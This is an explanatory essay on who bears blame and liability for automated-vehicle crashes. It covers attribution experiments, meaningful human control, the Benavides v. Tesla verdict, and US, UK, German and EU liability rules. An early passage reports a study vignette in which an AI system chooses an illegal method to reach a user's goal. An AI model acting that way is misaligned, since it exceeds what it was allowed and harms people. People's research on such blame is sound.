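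| Who made the decisions | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the system chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The system chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the blame moved from the person to the machine once the machine chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. Blame might shift similarly between a Level 2 car, which the driver supervises, and a Level 4 car, which chooses every manoeuvre. But the AI system in the story deliberately broke the law, whereas a car that mistakes a lorry for a barrier has not decided to do anything wrong, so the numbers don't apply to crashes.

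Another of their experiments added the system's developer to the story. Participants then saw the user, but not the AI system, as less of a cause. If this also happens with cars, a news report that leaves out the manufacturer could make the driver seem more responsible than one that mentions it.

### Ambulance crews who would blame themselves

People sometimes blame the humans in a vehicle even when nobody is supposed to be driving it. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible for a crash involving a future ambulance so highly automated that its crew did not have to use the wheel or pedals.

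| Most responsible | Ordinary journey | Emergency journey |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Automated system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Respondents who named the crew as responsible on both kinds of journey gave the crew about 85% of the responsibility. One respondent would leave the automation off if drivers might be held responsible for its crashes.

These results may reflect professional pride more than a view about automation. The staff were judging their own occupation, which includes a professional duty to look after everyone on board that a robotaxi passenger does not have. They all came from one station, and only one of them had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle. The survey asked about responsibility for operations rather than legal liability or blame.

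### Do people without a choice feel responsible?

The overseer's own sense of responsibility may differ from how outsiders judge her. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but a support system made all six, four, two or only one of them available, depending on the group. The researchers made the support correct in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

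Participants who could select only one action made better decisions than the others. They also felt less responsible, less like a cause of the crash and less knowledgeable. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between having two, four and six options.

People with several options felt more responsible than those who could only approve the machine's choice, even though nobody in any group could have saved the drone in the last emergency. It seems reasonable that people who could only approve felt less responsible, since they had little to answer for. Those with more options may have been thinking partly of their mistakes in earlier rounds. Having buttons to press may also have made them feel in control when they were not. If so, an overseer's guilt is poor evidence that she could have prevented the harm.

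A Level 2 driver can always brake or steer, so she has more than one option, unlike some participants in the experiment. The results apply more directly to a remote assistant who is shown only one route to approve. Even then, they are evidence of how she would feel, not of how an employer or a court would judge her. A driver is usually limited by time instead. If an alert comes 0.2 seconds before impact, she has no time to use the controls.

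### Where the machine's blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues examined how people assign blame when they want to blame the machine but aren't allowed to. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and the loss of a company's data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that supplied it. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

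About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. If the company should answer for its product, it should take on the system's 15%, raising its share to 55%. But in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system (73%), some of the system's share went to the user or the victim instead.

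This doesn't show that most of these jurors were unfair, because a juror who removes the system and enlarges everyone else's share of the blame in proportion will also give more to the user and the victim. After adjusting for this, the user or victim still got more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

The cases involved chatbots and deleted files, and the user had often given the system a careless instruction. A supervising driver has a clearer duty than those users, so jurors might shift more of the car's blame to her, or they might already have given her most of it. We can't tell which from the experiment. It does suggest how a moral crumple zone could form even if nobody wants to protect the company. Jurors who think the car was at fault have to assign its share of the blame elsewhere, and the few candidates include the driver and a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong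 place.

### The house in Katy, Texas

The opposite mistake is to blame the automation for something the driver did. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, her family said the driver had told the police he had engaged Autopilot. He also said he had passed out.

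NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account from 15 July, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, rather than Autopilot. The driver had engaged it, but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

This is strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed. Anyone who relied on the driver's first statement would probably have blamed the wrong party, at least for the acceleration. A driver has an obvious reason to mention the automation after a crash, and people who have read about earlier failures may find the explanation plausible and blame the machine for something the driver did.

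Some headlines overstated the evidence. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the agency found that the driver, not the software, caused it. The NTSB's account establishes that the accelerator was fully pressed, but not why. The driver might have pressed it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it. The Next Web also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which may suggest impatience with the system but don't show what he was doing that evening.

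Blame depends heavily on why the driver pressed the accelerator. A man who floors it to hurry the car along is reckless, but one who faints without warning is no more to blame than the commuter with the unforeseeable seizure. If he did faint, investigators would also have to ask whether the driver monitoring system could have detected it, and whether a car should accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street. Even if Tesla is right that the driver overrode its software, it could still have questions to answer about the car's design.

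Covering Katy reports that Tesla had given a similar account four days after the crash, and the NTSB's data support what Tesla said about the accelerator. If investigators had been unable to recover data from the car, the public would have had to choose between the driver's word and that of a company defending its product.

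## What would give a human real control over the car?

People often blame the person nearest the controls, even when she had little real control. One remedy is to judge her more fairly afterwards. Another is to set up the car, its maker and the rules so that somebody is in control before anything goes wrong. Philosophers call this meaningful human control, and its supporters hope it can close the responsibility gap. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025).

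### Tracking and tracing

Researchers who apply the idea to cars mostly rely on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from the observation that being present is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but lacks the information and options to control it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their two conditions from a theory of ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it can respond to good reasons for acting differently and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a person in the street needs help fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions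 to machines by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act.

The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. One check is to ask what it would do if a relevant fact changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A car that stops for every parked lorry in tests might be reacting to the cones around the lorries. It would then fail to stop for a lorry without cones, although the reason to stop is the same.

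The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, runs or uses the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect others, and also that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Philosophers use this idea for drunk drivers, who may be incapable of driving properly when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink. With an automated car, responsibility may trace back to a decision that someone other than the driver made years earlier.

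Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case that fails this requirement, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. If a company deliberately programmed its robotaxis to speed past schools, and its managers understood the danger and their own responsibility, the cars would be under meaningful human control, but the managers would be using that control badly.

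### A hand on the wheel and an empty seat

Suppose the commuter's Level 2 car is approaching the maintenance lorry at dusk, and her hand is on the wheel. The software has not recognised the lorry. She sees it but expects the car to brake. Tracking fails because neither she nor the car responds to the need to keep the worker safe. Tracing also fails, for the same reason as in the weapons example. The engineers know the system misses some stationary vehicles but assume the driver will deal with them. She knows she is responsible but does not know the system has this limit.

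The San Antonio crash partly fits this pattern. Ford had programmed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at motorway speeds, but the owner's manual did not mention this.

Now suppose a robotaxi with an empty driving seat approaches the same lorry. It slows down because people may be working there, and it would still slow down if the lorry had no cones or a different pattern on the back. The company's safety manager knows from tests which roads the car is unreliable on, can keep it off them, and accepts that she must answer for that decision. This car satisfies both conditions, although nobody inside it can steer.

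| | Supervised car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking succeeds if | The car and driver together respond to hazards, including those the software misses | The software responds to hazards and traffic rules, with help where it needs it |
| Tracking fails if | The driver leaves a hazard to a car that has not detected it | The software misreads a scene, or acts on a wrong answer from remote staff |
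| Tracing succeeds if | The driver knows the limits and can act on them, or someone at the company knows them and accepts responsibility | Someone who can restrict or stop the service knows its limits and accepts responsibility |
| Tracing fails if | The company relies on the driver to handle limits she doesn't know about | Each team thinks another team is responsible for the risk |

A robotaxi can fail these tests, as one did in Austin when it drove past a school bus without responding to the children's safety. A supervised car can meet them if its driver knows its limits, is watching and can correct it easily. But Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, warn that a design can formally assign control to a person while demanding more attention than a human can give. They think a driver without a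 fair opportunity to meet her obligations deserves less blame.

### Whose reasons should the car follow?

Tracking requires a car to respond to relevant human reasons, but does not determine whose reasons are relevant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match but also wants to arrive safely. She may not mind if the car goes slightly over the speed limit or ignores a stop sign that other drivers often ignore. The car therefore has to weigh her wishes against each other and against the law.

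*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes control over driving as strategic, tactical or operational. Going home is a strategic choice, overtaking a cyclist is a tactical one, and turning the wheel is operational. A robotaxi passenger can reasonably choose the destination without controlling how much space the car leaves beside a cyclist.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the public authority priority on traffic rules. They expect a car to follow all the rules, and sometimes unwritten conventions that serve road users' interests, but not necessarily one driver's interpretation of them. Mecacci and colleagues object that engineers who build in routine speeding would be changing the law without a vote. They acknowledge, in support of more flexibility, that a human driver stuck behind a strictly law-abiding car may attempt a dangerous overtake,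 and that people find it easier to predict a car that drives as they do.

Drivers are sometimes justified in breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a collision or stopping at the roadside to let an ambulance pass. A human driver can defend such a choice in court. Mecacci and colleagues doubt that near-future cars will have the moral sensitivity to recognise every justified exception, so it seems better for legislators or regulators to approve certain exceptions in advance.

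Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing while the passenger is hurrying to a match. The car should brake even if the pedestrian is breaking the law, because her safety matters more than getting the passenger there on time. Mecacci and colleagues note that if people learn that automated cars always stop, some may step out deliberately. This is a reason to enforce the rules or redesign the street, but not to make the car less likely to stop.

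A sensible order of priority would be to protect people from serious harm first, then obey the law, subject to approved exceptions, and then satisfy the driver or passenger within those limits. Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always favour one action over all others. Waiting behind a cyclist and overtaking with a wide gap might both be defensible, with neither clearly better. A possible reply is that the car may do either, provided somebody is answerable for how it chooses.

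### What interviews with Tesla users can establish

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) examines tracking through existing interviews with users of Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier version of Tesla's Level 2 system. The researchers classified whether the car had behaved in line with the users' reasons, and recorded how safe the users felt and how much they trusted the car.

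Interviews are a reasonable way to find mismatches. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a related study, reports interviews with Tesla users about why they used the systems, their experience with them, and the benefits and risks they saw. A driver who says that her car braked sharply for no reason is describing behaviour that did not fit her plan. But she can't report a hazard that both she and the car missed, and her account can't show whether anyone at Tesla understood the fault.

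The analysis also used a simple case in which two people shared one reason, safety, so it did not examine what a car should do when a driver wants to hurry and a cyclist wants more room. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) add in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that interviewers had not designed their questions to measure meaningful human control, so the answers allow only indirect conclusions about it.

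### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George and colleagues designed a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology to measure it more directly. They compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and a car. In haptic shared control, both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel the car pushing or resisting. In traded control, only one steers at a time. The car gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel, and gradually took over again once she had stopped applying it for more than a second.

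The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at the university. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of two-lane country road nine times, once manually and four times in each of the two automated modes. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could not brake or accelerate. Other traffic drove at 40 km/h, so participants repeatedly had to overtake in the oncoming lane.

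On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers measured how quickly participants reacted, how hard they turned the wheel, how often they opposed the car and how close in time they came to a collision. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. At the end they described their experiences in their own words.

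| | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster |
| Greatest steering force | Lower |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | Longer |
| Interventions | More frequent |
| Feeling of control, understanding the car and working together | Higher |
| Feeling that the car understood the driver | No clear difference |
| Feeling of responsibility | High in both, no clear difference |

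Participants steered better and felt more in control with shared steering, so behaviour and perception broadly agreed. Some of the difference in behaviour may come from the measurements, because the researchers defined the start of an intervention differently in the two modes. The rating results come from an exploratory analysis that made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

Within the drives, the agreement mostly disappeared. The researchers had predicted 15 links between particular behaviours and ratings but confirmed only one: the more a participant and the car pushed against each other, the less she felt that the car understood her. Participants who intervened more often did not reliably feel more responsible.

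Contrary to what the researchers expected, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency could explain this if drivers who felt in control watched less carefully. George and colleagues doubt it because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their analysis adjusts for the mode, so complacency could still have played a part within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. For example, a driver who narrowly avoids a motorcyclist by turning the wheel sharply might feel strongly in control.

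The car also did not understand the drivers, because it followed a route the researchers had recorded beforehand. Engineers could make drivers feel understood by reducing the resistance in the wheel, without making the car respond to their reasons. High ratings for feeling understood are therefore weak evidence of tracking. Participants felt responsible in both modes after researchers had told them to intervene, even though they could not brake, so feeling responsible does not show that a driver has enough control to justify that feeling.

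### Scoring a path past a cyclist

In their cyclist study, Suryana and colleagues try to build tracking into the software. A planning program first searches for a path, trying to keep it short, smooth, clear of obstacles and within the traffic rules. A second program makes the car follow this path. The supervision framework adds a third program, which keeps updating the 0-to-1 scores for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver.

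The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it has spent more than 5 seconds that close. The driver loses patience after a total of 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist:

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (seconds close behind − 10))

| Seconds close behind | Driver's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
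| 11 | 0.82 |
| 11.8 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.14 |

If anyone's score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new path. The planner can then temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the oncoming lane, so a path it would normally reject becomes acceptable. In the simulation, this happened after 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than the formula implies. The car overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached its goal after 18 seconds. Without the supervision framework, it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds.

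A low score prompts the planner to reconsider but doesn't show what to do instead. To find an alternative, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) compares whole paths. It averages each person's score over a path, multiplies that average by a weight for the person's importance, and adds the results. The candidate paths were staying behind and overtaking with a small, medium or large gap.

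When all three people had equal weight, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. This is an uncomfortable result for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons, and it probably follows from the formulas. With the 8-metre threshold, widening the gap from 1 metre to 2 raises the cyclist's safety score only from about 0.25 to 0.30. If the car has to cross the centre line by 2 metres instead of 1 to do this, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. That drop is about three times the cyclist's gain, although the extra metre may matter far more to the cyclist's safety.

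The researchers also multiply the total by a number that shrinks when the weights are unequal, to discourage engineers from ignoring anyone. But this number is the same for every path, so it can't change which path ranks first unless it reduces all the totals to zero. The weights are still a moral choice, which the researchers do not claim to have settled. They present the top-ranked path as a way to expose the conflict, not as permission to break the law.

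The method makes such choices visible, unlike software whose priorities nobody can inspect. A regulator could see that the formula favoured the small gap and demand a different formula or a minimum distance. The tests involved one cyclist in a simulation. Suryana and colleagues also acknowledge that a threshold cannot capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic.

### Is this control measurable, and does it only move the blame?

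Liu and Xu point out that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and is still too unclear to use directly in legislation. The Delft experiment also supports the critics, since most of its proposed measures did not match what drivers felt. A regulator can't approve a car for responding "sufficiently" to "relevant" reasons without deciding what those words mean.

Regulators could test parts of human control. They could change the colour of a lorry or remove its cones and check whether the car still stops. To examine tracing, they could ask the responsible manager to predict where the system will fail, compare her predictions with test results, and check that she can stop a release. Someone would still have to decide how many correct responses are enough, but every safety standard requires a similar decision.

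Another worry is that tracing merely finds a new person to blame. A company could name a junior safety officer as the responsible person and give her no power over the product, making her the moral crumple zone instead of the person in the car. Discussing the Uber crash in Tempe, Kozlovski answers that arbitrarily designating the test operator or an engineer does not satisfy tracing. The person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for her to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the purpose of tracing is to have people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to answer for it afterwards.

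This answers the objection about scapegoating, but a careful manager may still deserve no blame for a crash. In that case, tracing identifies a person who owes an explanation.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a more technical criticism, that tracking can do little to assign responsibility. A cyclist in the lane gives everyone a reason to avoid her, so responding to that reason doesn't put the car under any particular person's control. The criticism seems right about tracking alone, so the account also needs tracing to connect the car's behaviour to a particular person.

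### When more human input makes driving less safe

In every failure staged in the Delft experiment, the driver was right and the car was wrong. On real roads, the car may detect a vehicle in the driver's blind spot or brake before she could. George and colleagues suggest such cases for future research. If meaningful human control meant that the driver could always overrule the car, it would sometimes cause crashes.

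Suppose a driver and her car disagree 100 times about what to do, and she is right 70 times. If she always prevails, 30 decisions are wrong, and if the car always prevails, 70 are. Now suppose the car can reliably tell that it has the better view in 20 of the 30 cases where she is wrong. If it resists her only in those cases, 10 decisions are wrong.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system need not always follow the reasons of the person operating it, and can follow those of designers or legislators instead. A car that prevented full acceleration towards the end of a residential street would give its driver less power, but it could be under better human control if it followed a rule that somebody had carefully considered and would answer for. The driver would lose some freedom, which Mecacci and colleagues also raise as an objection to speed limiters and alcohol interlocks.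 The driver might also have a good reason to accelerate that the designers had not foreseen.

Changing the road can sometimes avoid this conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it drove in a lane separate from them. Its passengers would have nothing more to do, and the planners would have removed a situation that neither the car nor a supervising driver could be relied on to handle.

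## How does the law divide liability?

The worker injured beside the maintenance lorry needs to know who will pay his hospital bills. Courts mostly decide this using rules written for ordinary drivers and products. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to the first jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, shows how these rules work when a driver was careless and the car's design may also have been at fault.

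### Card Sound Road, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the dark, a few miles from his home in the Florida Keys, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but he was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph without turning off the automatic steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

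McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records his admission that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also accepted that reacting to stop signs was his job and not the car's.

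Other facts in the order counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned him about them. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

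McGee also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Like the drivers on Volvo's test track, he knew he had to supervise the car but still expected it to deal with the obstacle.

### Negligence, defects and warnings

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. McGee was clearly negligent, and the victims settled with him separately.

The claims against Tesla that reached the jury were for strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced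 foreseeable risks, and whether not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Both tests measure the car against what engineers knew when Tesla built it.

The plaintiffs named three features that the Model S should have had.

| Missing feature | How it might have helped | Tesla's side |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads | McGee would have had to steer for himself | He could still have sped and dropped his phone |
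| A camera that monitors the driver | The car could have noticed him looking down | Not industry custom in 2019 |
| Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car could have braked for the Tahoe | No car could do this in 2019, and false alarms could cause rear-end crashes |

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any car from 2019 with all three features. This objection is fair for the third feature but weaker for the other two, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, which used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped motorways.

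Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their own experts conceded that people use phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers run the same stop sign, and that blocking Autopilot would not have kept McGee from accelerating. But plaintiffs in a civil case only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Jurors could accept that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car and still think he probably did it because Autopilot was steering.

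A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that is not obvious. As the Chamber of Commerce says, nobody needs a warning against driving through a stop sign while looking for a phone, but it is less obvious that a car that detects a parked vehicle will keep steering towards it without sounding an alert. Tesla replied that it had given extensive warnings and that McGee had neither read nor followed them. If so, an alert in the car might have helped him even though more warnings in the manual would not have.

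Before trial, the judge dismissed two further claims, one for a manufacturing defect and one for negligent misrepresentation, according to the law firm WSHB. Tesla's marketing, the subject of the separate California case, still came up at trial as a reason to punish the company.

### How a third of the blame became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under comparative fault, jurors divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the victims could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla.

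| | Jury's valuation of the harm | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

Compensatory damages make up for a loss, while punitive damages punish a defendant and discourage others. The jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone. McGee pays nothing under the verdict because he was not a defendant, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the verdict requires it to pay.

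It mattered a great deal that the victims were not driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing. The same defect can therefore cost a carmaker nothing or millions of dollars, depending on who was hurt.

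### The arguments on appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash, because no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also says that the judge let the plaintiffs distract the jury with Elon Musk's predictions, accidents unlike this one and accusations about missing data. In its motion after the trial, Tesla also called the compensation excessive, since the jury awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

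The plaintiffs reply that jurors heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's reputation misled McGee about its safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). They have an advantage on liability because appeal judges ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, not whether they would have reached it themselves. McGee's confession shows that he was one cause of the crash, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

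Tesla has better arguments about the punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts have compared to criminal manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, notes that the case went to trial only on strict liability, so the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. It argues that a company that met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse does not come close to manslaughter. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. The plaintiffs can point to Tesla's own records, which showed that its system had logged 23 strikeouts for McGee and still let him restore Autopilot by shifting gears.

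The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters would calculate it from the $42.6 million that Tesla owes. The Chamber of Commerce argues that, on the judge's reading, a company 1% responsible for $1 million of harm could face $3 million in punitive damages while owing $10,000 in compensation. A defender of her reading could answer that someone else's fault doesn't make the victims' injuries any smaller. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensation.

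| If the appeals court | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| Upholds everything | $242.6 million |
| Applies the cap to Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Limits punishment to the amount of Tesla's compensation | $85.1 million |
| Removes the punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Rejects liability | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to reverse the judgment, or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit liability for driver-assistance systems failed in March 2026. On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026), and no ruling seems to have followed by late 2026.

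### One crash under three rules

Suppose the commuter is looking at the navigation screen when her car hits the worker. The system had not recognised the lorry and gave no takeover request. The worker's losses come to $1 million. The commuter has $100,000 of liability insurance and no other money to pay him.

In the United States, if the system is Level 2, the supervising driver is normally the first to be held responsible. Police can cite or charge her, as prosecutors charged the test operator in the Tempe case. The worker can sue her for negligence without proving anything about the software. To recover money from the manufacturer, he has to prove a defect, which takes expensive experts. If he succeeds and a jury divides the fault as in *Benavides*, he gets $330,000 from the manufacturer and $100,000 from her insurer. He doesn't recover the remaining $570,000 unless he lives in a state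 that lets him collect the whole sum from either the manufacturer or the driver. If he can't prove a defect, he gets only the $100,000 from her insurer.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised system is driving. She can still commit other offences, such as driving without insurance, and she must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. A company is responsible for the system. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false safety information. In the worker's case, police could not prosecute the commuter for careless driving.

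Parliament passed this Act in May 2024, but the immunity was not yet available at the end of 2026. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages and plan to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. They gave priority to permits for pilot driverless taxi and bus services, which they promised for spring 2026. Until the rest is in force, the ordinary law on careless driving applies to someone whose car is steering itself.

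Even when someone is immune from prosecution, the worker still needs compensation. Germany's Road Traffic Act provides it by making the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for injuries that its operation causes, regardless of fault. The main exception is for injuries caused by an outside event, such as a natural disaster. Keepers must carry insurance, and the worker can claim directly from the insurer. The act caps this liability at €5 million for deaths and injuries in an ordinary accident and €10 million when an automated system was driving. If the insurer thinks the software was defective, it can pay the worker and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

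The UK chose a similar order in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The rule covers only cars the government has recognised as self-driving, and the government does not appear to have recognised any.

| | US practice for Level 2 | UK immunity | Keeper or insurer first |
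|---|---|---|---|
| Can police charge the commuter for the driving? | Yes | No, while an authorised system drives | A matter for criminal law |
| What must the worker prove? | Her carelessness, or a defect | Immunity doesn't settle compensation | That the car's operation (Germany) or self-driving (UK) caused his injury |
| What does he receive? | $430,000 at best in this example | | $1 million |
| Who bears the cost in the end? | Her insurer, the manufacturer and the worker himself | | The manufacturer if the insurer proves a defect, otherwise the insurer |

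The British rules apply only if the car was allowed to drive itself, so the two cases are not quite comparable. If the commuter had been supervising a Level 2 system, British police could charge her, and her insurer would pay because she was negligent. In Germany the worker would receive compensation either way, which helps someone who can't know which system was running in the car that hit him.

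When an insurer pays the victim first, it may not be worth its while to recover the money from the manufacturer. If proving a software defect costs $200,000 in expert work, an insurer has no reason to pursue the manufacturer over a $50,000 claim. Every owner's premium then rises slightly, and the company that could fix the software pays nothing. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims could combine them, but only if it notices that they are similar.

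### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to hold the manufacturer liable. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so two identical cars could fall under different rules if the manufacturer put one on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

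The new directive treats software as a product in its own right, while the old one left open whether it was. The supplier of a faulty perception program can therefore be liable as well as the carmaker. A manufacturer also stays responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the software, and can be liable for a defective update or for failing to supply one the car needed to remain safe. If an update changes an older car substantially, the directive's preamble suggests that the date of the update should determine which rules apply, so cars already on the road may come under the new rules one by one.

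The new rules on proof may matter more to someone like the worker. Under the old directive he had to prove the damage, the defect and the connection between them, often without access to the company's records. Now, if he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the car was defective if the company refuses, if the car did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused his injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

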